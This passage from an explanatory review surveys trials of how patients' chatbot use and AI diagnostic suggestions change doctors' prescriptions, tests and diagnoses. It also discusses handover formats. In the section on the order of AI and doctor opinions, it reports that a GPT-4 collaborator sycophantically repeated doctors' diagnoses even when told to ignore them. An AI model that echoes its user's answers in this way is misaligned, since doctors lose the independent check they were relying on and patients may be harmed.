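| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The results for prescriptions and tests hold when the researchers allow for similarities among patients of the same doctor, and when they count only each patient's first visit during the month. The fall in return visits is much less certain and could be due to chance. Spending on drugs fell a little and spending on tests may have risen, so the total cost of a visit stayed roughly the same, at about 206 yuan.

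Chen and colleagues randomized which patients could use the chatbot, but not what advice it gave. Patients who had organized their symptoms and questions beforehand might have needed fewer drugs regardless of what the chatbot said about medication. The experiment's public registration, Chen's *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (2025), lists prescriptions and diagnostic tools among the main outcomes but contains no prediction that cautious advice would change them in opposite directions. A stronger test would give some patients a chatbot that warns about drugs and others one that warns equally about unnecessary tests.

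### From those offered the chatbot to those who used it

The 4.6-point fall in prescriptions is an average over everyone who received the link, including the 83% who never used it. If the offer had no effect on those people, the whole difference came from the 17% who used the chatbot, which implies a fall of 27 points among users (4.6 divided by 0.17). The same calculation for the 2.7-point rise in testing gives a rise of 16 points among users. The plausible ranges are wide, at 19 to 34 points for the fall in prescriptions and 7 to 25 for the rise in testing.

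The division is valid only if the offer affected treatment solely by getting people to use the chatbot. The hospital's message could break this assumption. According to Chen's registration, it prompted patients with access to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit, while the others received only the usual confirmation. Someone could ignore the link but still follow the message's advice by searching the web or writing down some questions.

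If the message alone lowered the prescription rate by 2 points among everyone who received it, the chatbot would account for only 2.6 of the 4.6 points, and its effect on users would be about 15 points instead of 27. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. One reason to take it seriously is that a 27-point fall is a lot to expect when most users sent one message and read one reply.

The smaller figures don't depend on the assumption. They measure what happens when a hospital sends patients a link and some encouragement. The larger figures, even if correct, apply only to the kind of patient who takes up such an offer. Older patients mostly didn't take it up, and they might react differently.

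### Which doctors changed

When Chen and colleagues surveyed the doctors after the experiment, some said that medical knowledge patients had picked up elsewhere was "very helpful". Among these doctors, offering patients the chatbot lowered the prescription rate by about 10 percentage points and raised the testing rate by about 9. Among the rest, the prescription rate fell by 3.5 points and the testing rate hardly changed.

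Doctors were also asked about authority, with a similar result. Those who strongly agreed that patients should closely follow their recommendations changed less than their colleagues. Their prescriptions still fell by about 3 points, compared with about 7 among the others, so Chen and colleagues' description of the effects as largely absent in this group is too strong for prescriptions.

In Sichuan, the decisions of doctors who welcomed outside knowledge changed most. This complicates part of the expert's-responsibility view, because several clinicians who hold it advise colleagues to welcome what patients have read and discuss it with them. Openness may help a doctor find out where an idea came from, but it doesn't seem to protect the doctor from being influenced by it. The doctors' attitudes weren't randomly assigned, though, and receptive doctors may differ from others in specialty or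 in the patients they see.

Doctors who had prescribed heavily before the experiment also changed more. Use of traditional Chinese medicine fell by about 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed it more often than their department's median, compared with 0.5 among the others. For antibiotics, the falls were about 2.2 and 0.3 points. This is consistent with informed patients restraining excessive prescribing, although heavy prescribers also had more prescriptions to cut.

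Testing may have risen because doctors were granting patients' requests, or because they were protecting themselves against possible complaints from better-informed patients. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, because testing rose mainly among receptive doctors, but they acknowledge that their study design cannot separate the two.

### What faded and what lasted

Exposed doctors gave patients without the link much the same care as unexposed doctors did, and the difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. But only about one in twelve visits to exposed doctors followed a chat with the hospital's chatbot. Doctors who saw chatbot users all day might change their habits.

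The researchers also followed the patients' later visits, from October to December 2025. By then the chatbot links had long expired, and patients who had been offered the chatbot were as likely as the others to receive a prescription. They were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, against an average of 21%. They may have used other AI tools or continued to want tests. But the result is borderline, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive.

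Chatbot users were younger and more often in formal jobs. Because the effects didn't spread to other patients, any benefit or harm would affect mostly people like them.

### Compliance and communication

In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients who had been offered the chatbot said they intended to follow all of the doctor's advice, compared with 90% of other patients. Adjusting for differences among patients and among doctors reduced the gap to 4.1 points. Patients offered the chatbot were also slightly less likely to be very satisfied (83% compared with 86%) or to find communication with the doctor very smooth.

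These answers deserve some caution because only 13% of patients responded, and the rate was lower among those with the link. If respondents had used the chatbot no more often than other patients, a 4-point average drop would mean that about one user in four no longer intended to comply fully, which seems like a large effect for a brief chat. The hospital's records show that patients with the link bought the drugs and completed the tests their doctors ordered about as often as the other patients, though records of purchases can't show whether anyone took the drugs as directed.

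Doctors in the exposed group rated communication more favorably than those in the unexposed group. In the exposed group, 25% said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19% in the unexposed group, and 37% said communication was very smooth, compared with 31%. But they also rated their patients as less compliant, by about 6 points. With 171 doctors answering, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The doctors were also describing all their patients, most of whom had never opened the chatbot.

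Both sides could be right about communication, because a patient can give a clearer account and still leave disappointed if they expected the doctor to answer every question the chat had raised. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier Chinese experiment in which people posing as patients showed some knowledge of antibiotics. Doctors prescribed them fewer antibiotics but treated them less politely.

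Other evidence on compliance is mixed. Chen and colleagues note that people with a medical professional in the family tend to follow medical advice less closely, so the effect may come from having another source of expertise, whether or not it is AI. Ding and Wang found that interviewees mostly treated small differences between the AI and the doctor as a reason to ask questions or see another doctor, not to reject the advice. Some said the AI's explanations made them less suspicious that doctors were prescribing too much. The interviewees were describing their own behaviour, and the study didn't compare them with patients who hadn't used AI.

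In the Sichuan survey, 81% of respondents who had used the chatbot said they had told the doctor about it, whereas many of Ding and Wang's interviewees did not mention their use of AI. The hospital had supplied the chatbot, which probably made it easier to mention. If so, a hospital can make a chat's influence more visible by offering the chatbot itself.

### A change in treatment, not a measure of error

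Nobody checked whether the prescriptions and tests were appropriate. A visit without antibiotics counts the same way in these results whether withholding them was good care, as it is for a cold, or a dangerous mistake, as it is for bacterial pneumonia. Overprescribing is common in China, particularly of antibiotics, so many of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary, but that is an inference from the country's general record. The extra tests could equally have caught illnesses or wasted money.

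The only measure close to a health outcome is whether patients returned within two weeks. It is uncertain and hard to interpret, because patients might stay away if they have recovered, feel confident enough to manage alone, or have gone to another hospital.

The experiment also provides little evidence about diagnostic error. The hospital's records include diagnoses, but Chen and colleagues do not compare them with any independent judgement of what was wrong. They registered plans to examine medical notes and the length of visits, and the paper reports no effects on either. A patient who says "I'd rather not take antibiotics" can change the treatment without changing the doctor's opinion of the illness. So the experiment shows that a conversation with an assistant can change what happens in a later consultation, but not that it anchors the doctor's diagnosis.

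The results complicate the finding from American veterans' hospitals, where doctors tested less for a lung clot when the triage note mentioned heart failure. In Sichuan, patients with access to a chatbot had more tests. Both findings can be true, because Chen and colleagues counted tests of any kind, and some may have served only to confirm an explanation the patient already had. A chatbot that readily recommends tests might help the breathless man if it prompted a scan of his lungs, but its warnings about drugs could harm him if they made him hesitate to take the anti-clotting drug he needed afterwards.

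### Trials that look at the diagnosis

Other trials come closer to measuring how AI affects the doctor's own judgement, though in most of them the AI's opinion reaches the doctor in writing rather than through the patient. The largest, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes, then wrote the specialist a report containing the history, suggested tests and preliminary diagnoses. Patients in the comparison group saw the specialist without using PreA.

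Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were simply adopting PreA's conclusions. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes on PreA patients from notes on other patients, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They conclude that PreA did not detectably change specialists' decisions.

That is reassuring but far from conclusive. More than a quarter of the specialists' notes that were compared with PreA's reports contained no diagnosis. A classifier that looks for general differences across 24 specialties could also miss a small number of patients whose diagnosis the report had changed. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably changed at least some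 decisions.

PreA's diagnoses matched the specialist's in two-thirds of cases, and open disagreement was rare. But the specialist had read PreA's report first, so the agreement could mean either that PreA was right or that the specialist followed it.

Patients' experiences differed from those in Sichuan. PreA users found communication easier than the comparison group did (4.0 compared with 3.4 on a five-point scale) and were more satisfied, even though their consultations were more than a minute shorter. One likely reason for the difference from Sichuan is that the specialist had already seen the report, so patients did not have to raise or defend the chatbot's ideas themselves. But the two chatbots and the two groups of patients also differed in other ways, and PreA's users knew they were testing something new.

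*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's diagnostic system AMIE in Boston with 100 patients who had booked urgent care appointments. AMIE took each patient's history and showed them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked each patient's medical record for the final diagnosis, which was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases.

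The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE changed the doctors' decisions. The 90% figure could also be too high, because doctors who had access to AMIE's list wrote at least part of the record the researchers used to judge it. Any doctor who followed a wrong suggestion would have made AMIE look more accurate. In Google's larger trial of an assistant for preparing for visits, Tan and colleagues surveyed participants straight after the chat, so they have no data on the doctors' decisions.

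Two registered trials could fill part of the gap. In *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) plan to compare three groups of about 50 visits each in China. In the first group, the doctor receives an AI summary of the patient's complaint, history and earlier tests. In the second, the AI also proposes a diagnosis and a plan. The third follows the clinic's usual procedure. They will measure the doctors' accuracy against an expert's diagnosis. The trial comes close to testing the observations-first view directly, because doctors in the first group see the facts without the AI's conclusion. However, with 50 visits per group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference in accuracy, of 20 percentage points or more. The registration contains no results.

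The other trial, *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026), tests how doctors respond to patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis. It involves between 288 and 960 doctors who give consultations online, with AI systems playing the patients. Some doctors receive an ordinary inquiry, some hear that an AI has suggested a diagnosis, and others hear that the suggestion came from a friend of a friend. The patient profiles are otherwise identical. The researchers know the right diagnosis in each case, so they can count the doctors' errors. They also record how long doctors take to reply and how they explain themselves.

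Comparing an AI's suggestion with one from a friend of a friend is useful. If both lead doctors astray equally, the problem is diagnoses that patients bring with them in general, and changing how AI assistants behave would solve only part of it. If doctors discount one source but follow the other, it matters whether patients reveal where their explanation came from. The experiment was due to finish in February 2026, but Burtch and the other investigators do not appear to have published any results.

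## Whether an early suggestion helps more than it harms

No published trial has counted the mistakes doctors make and avoid when patients arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis. But experiments in which doctors were given an earlier diagnosis provide enough data to estimate how often a chatbot's diagnosis must be right to do more good than harm.

### How often a suggestion has to be right

Let a0 be the share of cases a doctor gets right without any suggestion, aR the share after hearing a right suggestion, and aW the share after hearing a wrong one. If suggestions are right with probability p, the doctor's accuracy with them is p × aR + (1 − p) × aW. Suggestions help on balance when this is higher than a0, which means

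p > (a0 − aW) / (aR − aW)

The break-even rate is the accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion, divided by the sum of that loss and the accuracy gained after a right one. If the loss is three times the gain, suggestions have to be right more than three-quarters of the time to help more than they harm.

In Meyer and colleagues' test of students in Basel, 48 of 52 recognized the heart attack unaided, 49 of 52 did after hearing the right diagnosis, and 14 of 52 did after hearing the wrong one. To break even, suggestions would therefore have to be right (48 − 14) / (49 − 14), or 97%, of the time. This figure depends heavily on the one extra student who was right in the second group, but it would still be 89% if the right diagnosis had made all 52 students correct.

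No physicians in Basel heard the right diagnosis, so their aR is unknown. Even if hearing it would have made every physician correct, the most favourable assumption, an early suggestion would have to be right at least 86% of the time to help more than it harms. Because the groups were small, the loss from the wrong diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 50 percentage points, which puts this minimum between about 68% and 91%.

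People without medical training had a lower break-even point in an experiment on skin cancer. For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 of them to judge whether moles in 12 photographs were melanomas, with and without a prediction from an AI system. The researchers chose the photographs so that the prediction was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

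| Who received the suggestion | Gain when it was right | Loss when it was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Basel | 2 points | 65 points | 97% |
| Physicians in Basel | at most 5 points | 30 points | at least 86% |
| Lay people, prediction only | 8.6 points | 14.6 points | 63% |
| Lay people, heat map | 9.5 points | 15.3 points | 62% |
| Lay people, similar images | 10.9 points | 17.0 points | 61% |
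| Lay people, language model's explanation | 13.4 points | 21.1 points | 61% |

The language model's explanations increased both the gain and the loss but hardly changed the break-even point. Because the AI was right 83% of the time, participants who read the explanations improved by 7.7 points on average. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, likewise told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong prediction hurt people more than a right one helped them, and that the average rose because the researchers "were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

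For a patient who has consulted a chatbot, p is the accuracy of the explanation that reaches the doctor, and that explanation may differ from the one the chatbot gave. Lutton (2026) reports on a trial in which people named the right skin condition from photographs 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% without it. Panels of dermatologists were right 36.2% of the time. In the British experiment with imagined illnesses, only about a third of people who had consulted a language model named a relevant condition. These rates are far below 86%, although people using the latest assistants would probably do better.

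### Why easy cases set a high bar

A simple model explains much of the difference between these break-even points. Suppose a fraction a0 of doctors would be right without a suggestion, and a fraction s adopt whatever diagnosis they hear while the rest ignore it. A right suggestion helps only doctors who would have been wrong, so it raises average accuracy by s × (1 − a0), and a wrong one lowers it by s × a0 because it harms only those who would have been right. If a fraction p of suggestions are right, their average effect is s × (p − a0), so they break even when p equals a0.

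Doctors who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones benefit only if the source is more accurate than they are. How easily they are swayed changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Doctors recognize a textbook heart attack about 95% of the time, and few sources could improve on that. In a case that only 20% of doctors get right, a source that is right 30% of the time would help.

This result is the same whether or not the assistant and the doctor tend to misdiagnose the same cases. If they do, right suggestions correct fewer of the doctor's mistakes and wrong suggestions cause fewer new ones, and the two changes cancel out.

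Real people are often somewhat better at telling right predictions from wrong ones than the model assumes. Xu's lay participants were right 69.7% of the time unaided, but their break-even point was about 61%, so they must have followed right predictions more readily than wrong ones. The students in Basel showed no sign of this, since their break-even point was 97%, above their unaided accuracy of 92%.

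The model also affects how to read Xu's results for doctors. In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. Unaided, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI suggestions, which were right about 79% of the time, raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong suggestions did almost no harm. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians, and Columbia DBMI calls it a "firewall".

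But these physicians rarely got those cases right even without a wrong suggestion, so adopting every one would have lowered their accuracy on them by only about 11 points. The experiment can't show how physicians would respond to a wrong diagnosis in a case they would usually get right, as in Basel, where about a third of the physicians missed the heart attack. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of doctors using AI, describes another experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations did lower clinicians' accuracy. Pictures explaining the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

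Xu and colleagues have some better evidence that expertise helps, because they gave the same skin-disease task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. However, this measure partly reflects a lack of skill, because someone who couldn't have diagnosed the other cases anyway would also count as deferential. That makes it less surprising that deferential lay participants started out less accurate than the others, at 65.8% compared with 72.5%.

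*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that AI suggestions were especially useful to junior specialists diagnosing rare diseases, where their unaided accuracy was lowest. The doctors occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, but their overall accuracy improved substantially.

A clot in the lung isn't rare, but doctors in the American veterans' hospitals usually missed it at first in patients like the breathless man. So an assistant that prompts him to mention a clot could help even if it is only moderately reliable.

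The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a clot is much worse than ordering a scan that finds nothing. Suppose it is ten times as bad, and mentioning a clot is equally likely to prompt a scan whether or not the patient has one. Mentioning a clot is then worthwhile if its probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. So a suggestion that is usually wrong can still be useful, provided the doctor treats it as something to check.

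### Lists for family doctors

The simulated patient in Basel named a single diagnosis. London researcher Olga Kostopoulou and her colleagues instead gave family doctors a long list of possible diagnoses, and the doctors' diagnoses became more accurate.

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 150 Greek family doctors to three groups. Each doctor diagnosed nine invented patients on a computer, reading a short description of each patient and then requesting more information. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before requesting any information. Another saw a list only after giving a diagnosis, which they could then change. The control group saw no list.

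Doctors who saw the list early had 1.67 times the control group's odds of being right. Those who saw it late rarely changed their diagnosis. Combining these results with those of an earlier British trial of the same design gave an odds ratio of 1.40 for early lists. That would raise the accuracy of a doctor who is otherwise right 60% of the time to about 68%.

The group later built the lists into a computer system and tested it in consultations between doctors and actors playing patients. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) report in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* that accuracy improved again, without a significant increase in the length of consultations or the number of tests. Doctors recorded mostly observations related to their final diagnosis when they worked without the system, but with it they also recorded observations relevant to other possibilities.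 They seem to have searched more widely, whereas the students in Basel who heard "pulmonary embolism" often failed to ask about the pain that would have suggested a heart problem.

These trials are good evidence that early suggestions can help, but they didn't test the harm a wrong suggestion might do. The lists contained the right diagnosis, often among about 20 possibilities, and didn't recommend any one of them. A patient is unlikely to pass on a list like that, since people in the British experiment usually listed only one or two conditions after a chat. The results therefore favour an assistant that names alternatives, but only if those alternatives reach the doctor.

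### Why the lists might work

Kourtidis and colleagues expected lists to help by making doctors less certain of their first idea. They tested this in three online experiments with family doctors in England and found no consistent effect.

In the first, 194 doctors each diagnosed two patients, one with chest pain and one with breathlessness, and saw a list for one of the two. They gave an initial diagnosis, rated their certainty out of 10, and then read further information that could fit more than one condition. Certainty fell by 0.99 points with a list and 0.72 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the breathlessness case alone, certainty fell about 0.4 points more with the list, a small but reliable difference. Doctors changed their diagnosis about half the time with or without a list.

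In the second experiment, which used shorter lists, 248 doctors could request up to seven further pieces of information, which the researchers had written to be uninformative. Doctors requested about four whether or not they had a list, but those with a list rated the information as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

One possible reason is that doctors saw their own diagnosis on the list and took it as confirmation. For the third experiment, the researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and recruited new doctors. Among doctors whose first diagnosis was the most likely one, 18.9% changed their minds when the list omitted it, compared with 9.4% when the list included it. But 18% of doctors who had seen no list also changed their minds. Removing the diagnosis may have undone the harm from including it, without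 making the list useful. The comparison between the two lists is weaker than a single randomized experiment, because the researchers recruited the two groups of doctors separately.

The doctors' initial certainty predicted their behaviour much more consistently. In the second experiment, each additional point of certainty was associated with about 8% fewer requests for information and 32% lower odds of changing the diagnosis. Doctors who were more certain also rated the uninformative details as more supportive of their diagnosis.

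The experiments didn't randomly assign these levels of certainty, so doctors may have been more certain because they knew more about the condition. Keeping a diagnosis after reading uninformative details can also be reasonable. The experiments measured changes of mind rather than accuracy, so they don't show how often confidence led doctors to make mistakes.

Unlike the earlier trials, these experiments also had doctors write down a diagnosis before seeing the list. This could explain why the lists had little effect, since, as Kourtidis and colleagues acknowledge, the doctors may have been less willing to change a diagnosis they had already written down. In that respect, the lists resembled the late ones that had failed in Greece.

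A list may confirm a doctor's first idea, which matters for the full-answer view. If the breathless man reports that the chatbot suggested heart failure or a clot, a doctor who already suspects heart failure may feel reassured and pay little attention to the clot. Mentioning the flight would give the doctor a reason to take the clot more seriously.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

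If a suggestion can influence a doctor's first idea, waiting until the doctor has formed one might preserve independent judgement. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared giving the AI's suggestion before and after doctors formed their own view. The 70 participants were American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. They had an hour to work on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator.

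In one group, the doctors read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first and then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI could also compare the two analyses and criticize each proposed diagnosis. Other doctors graded the final answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

Doctors who saw the AI first scored an average of 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before consulting it and 82% after. Both orders helped, but the trial was too small to detect a 3-point difference between them. On the parts that mattered most for treatment, the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher.

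The AI's advice sometimes did harm. In the group that saw it second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. This group responded much more than the Greek doctors had to late suggestions, perhaps because the AI criticized its members' own answers instead of giving them a list.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Telling the AI to disregard the doctor's answers didn't reliably prevent this. The researchers connect this influence with sycophancy.

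Xu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about putting the AI first. They varied the order in both experiments, and participants who saw the AI's prediction first later reconsidered their answers with the prediction hidden. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was about 8 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first, though this could be due to chance. Among physicians who read a language model's explanation, it was 19 points higher. However, the 153 physicians were split among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to only three or four people.

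The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because the order made no detectable difference to participants' final accuracy in Xu's experiments either. Putting the AI first seemed to make people follow it more often. That can improve average accuracy if the AI is usually right, but it makes the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored 87% and the doctors alone scored 75%. Suppose seeing the AI first led an extra fifth of doctors to adopt its answer. By the simple model, the doctors' average score would rise by 0.2 × (87 − 75), or 2.4 points, close to the 3-point difference between the groups. If the AI had scored 63%, the same deference would have lowered the average by 2.4 points. Deference could therefore have helped the doctors in this trial, though the calculation doesn't prove that it caused the difference.

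In Everett's trial, waiting may also have made the AI less likely to point out what the doctors had missed, because it read their answers before giving its opinion. Xu's trial didn't have this problem, because its AI based its prediction on the photograph alone.

A patient's chatbot has usually answered before the doctor says anything, so the doctor can't influence its answer. That favours having the doctor form an opinion before hearing it. Xu and colleagues recommend this order for clinicians using AI, and a doctor could follow it by asking about symptoms before asking what the chatbot said. The case for this order is strongest when the patient's suggestion is less accurate than the doctor's own opinion, because following the suggestion more often would then do more harm than good.

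### A recommendation, a list or a warning

The form of the advice also matters. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms with 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for invented patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some saw only the treatment the AI ranked best, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw up to three to avoid. An expert panel had already rated every possible choice.

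| Advice shown | Best choices made by physicians | Best choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made reliably better decisions when the AI gave a single recommendation than when it gave options to avoid. They also did better than with no advice, though that difference could be due to chance. Even an equal result would be surprising, because the AI's recommendation was among the best choices only 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. If physicians had either followed it blindly or ignored it, as the simple model assumes, their decisions should have become worse on average.

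Many physicians seem to have used the recommendation as a starting point. When it was poor, they often chose a treatment next to it on the grid of possible doses, and these neighbouring choices were much more likely to be good than choices further away. Physicians who saw the recommendation also chose that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and this increase was no smaller when the recommendation was poor.

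Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen only one recommendation. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Physicians who saw several options complained of confusion more often, and one called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

Kostopoulou's lists succeeded, but on a different task. Her family doctors could use a list to decide what to ask next. Sivaraman's physicians already had the case information and had to choose a treatment, so seeing several options still left them with that choice. A diagnosis also can't always be adjusted like a dose, since no small change turns "heart failure" into "a clot in the lung."

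The AI in this experiment had performed well when Sivaraman and colleagues compared its recommendations with the treatment of 6,928 earlier patients, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. So although a suggestion doesn't need to be as accurate to help more than it harms in difficult cases, the AI may also be less accurate in them.

Longer explanations don't necessarily help doctors use advice well. In Xu's study, primary care physicians gained most from a bare prediction and least from one with a language model's explanation, although the 8-point difference could be due to chance. The explanations did seem to help physicians match their confidence more closely to their accuracy. In a conceptual paper with no new experiment, Lack and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers and users should stop asking models to explain their answers, because the explanations may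 not reflect how the model reached its answers.

Patients often shorten an assistant's explanation to a few words. A doctor who hears "The chatbot thought it was my heart" gets the prediction without the confidence rating that Xu's participants saw.

### When agreement is worth less than it seems

An early suggestion can also reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose two diagnoses start out equally likely, and an assistant picks the right one 80% of the time. The diagnosis it picks is then 80% likely, or 4 to 1. If an equally accurate doctor independently reaches the same diagnosis, the odds rise to 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. If the doctor only echoes the assistant, the probability stays at 80%.

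Most doctors would be somewhere in between. If a doctor echoes the assistant half the time and judges independently the other half, agreement raises the odds that the assistant is right to 6 to 1, or an 86% chance. But this doctor would correct only 40% of the assistant's mistakes, compared with 80% for a doctor who always judges independently.

In this example, a doctor who rejects the assistant's diagnosis can't have been echoing it, so the disagreement returns the odds to even, just as a fully independent doctor's would. A patient should therefore take a doctor's disagreement with the chatbot seriously, and be more careful about treating agreement as confirmation than many of Ding and Wang's interviewees were.

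Even the 94% figure depends on the two opinions being more independent than they usually are in a real consultation. If the breathless man doesn't mention the flight to the assistant or the doctor, both may choose heart failure because they're missing the same fact. Keeping the assistant's conclusion from the doctor prevents it from influencing the doctor's opinion, but both opinions still rest on the man's account. An examination or a scan can add evidence that doesn't come from him.

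The problem is harder to see when the doctor also consults an AI. Of the 70 doctors in Everett's trial, 27 already used generative AI at least weekly, though doctors who volunteer for such a trial are probably more interested in it than most. Suppose a patient's chatbot suggests heart failure, the doctor asks the same model and gets the same answer, and the doctor then agrees. Three sources seem to have reached the same conclusion. If each were independent and favoured heart failure by 4 to 1, then starting from even odds, the combined odds would be 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if the second chat repeats the first and the doctor follows it, the probability is still 80%.

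Everett and colleagues found that their model sometimes suggested different diagnoses for an identical case, so asking a model again can reveal that its first answer was unstable. But a model that gives the same answer twice may just be repeating a mistake. A different model would probably be a better check, although it may have been trained on much of the same material.

The second AI's answer can also depend on what the doctor types. If the doctor enters "patient with worsening heart failure", it receives the first AI's conclusion as part of the case and may repeat it, as Everett's AI repeated the doctors' diagnoses. A doctor who wants a more independent opinion could enter the symptoms, the flight and the examination findings without a proposed diagnosis. But a doctor who has already accepted heart failure may never ask about recent travel, and so may not know about the flight.

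## What a good handover from an assistant would contain

A handover note is a short summary that the user can take from an assistant conversation to a professional. If the breathless man brought one, the doctor could learn about his flight even if nobody asked about it. No trial has yet shown how the contents of such a note affect the accuracy of the doctor's diagnosis. The closest research comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses constantly hand patients over to one another.

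### How professionals hand over a patient

Most of this research concerns two formats. The first, SBAR, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor about the breathless man might say that he is short of breath and getting worse (situation), that he has had heart failure for four years and flew on Monday (background), that she suspects a clot (assessment) and that the doctor should come now (recommendation).

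I-PASS is named after its five elements. The outgoing doctor says how sick the patient is (illness severity), tells the story so far (patient summary), lists the remaining tasks (action list) and explains what might go wrong and what to do about it (situation awareness). In the last step, synthesis, the incoming doctor repeats the essentials back so either of them can catch a misunderstanding.

Starmer et al. (2014) introduced the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They compared 5,516 admissions before the change with 5,224 after it. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and cases of preventable harm from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

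The study had no comparison group, and the nurses who searched the records for errors knew which period they were looking at, though the doctors who classified each suspected error did not. Harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests the patients in the second period weren't simply easier to treat. Communication improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six, so a better handoff doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

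The hospitals also changed much more than the format. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop and practised in role plays, and senior colleagues watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Starmer acknowledges that the study can't show which parts of this package mattered. A patient with a note from a chatbot has had no such training, and the doctor reading it may never have seen one.

Later studies mostly confirm that people can learn to leave less out. Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2022) found in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* that, across 32 hospitals, the share of spoken handoffs containing all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. Community and teaching hospitals made similar gains. In orthopaedic surgery, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient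 Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

An AHRQ review concludes that the structured handover tool I-PASS probably improves patients' outcomes and that another, SBAR, may do so. It found no evidence from more than one site for any other structured tool. Much of the research on SBAR measures how well staff communicate or how confident they feel. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover*, a meta-analysis, also reports a strong suspicion that studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

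A fixed format can also cause omissions. According to *patient handoff protocols*, a trade-press summary of research, staff who follow a protocol sometimes leave out valuable information that it doesn't list. An assistant that filled in a standard form for heart patients could leave out the man's flight, even if he had mentioned it.

### Whether a structured handoff stops a wrong diagnosis

In the nine-hospital study, errors related to diagnosis fell 36%, from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, while errors overall fell 23%. But the diagnostic category combined wrong, delayed and missed diagnoses, and Starmer did not report how many had come from an earlier team. Doctors may have reached some diagnoses sooner because the handoff reminded them to check a test result, without questioning anything they had inherited.

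Smith, Buzalko and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy*, recorded phone calls in which emergency doctors at a Nebraska hospital handed patients over to internal medicine. They analysed what the doctors told each other in 110 calls from before the hospital introduced an extended version of SBAR and 110 from after.

| Content of the call | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
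| Working diagnosis | 95% | 95% |
| How certain the doctor was of it | 76% | 77% |
| Test results | 83% | 86% |
| Findings from the physical examination | 35% | 29% |
| Tests or tasks still pending | 24% | 32% |
| Chance to ask questions | 71% | 83% |
| Agreement on where the patient should go | 42% | 63% |

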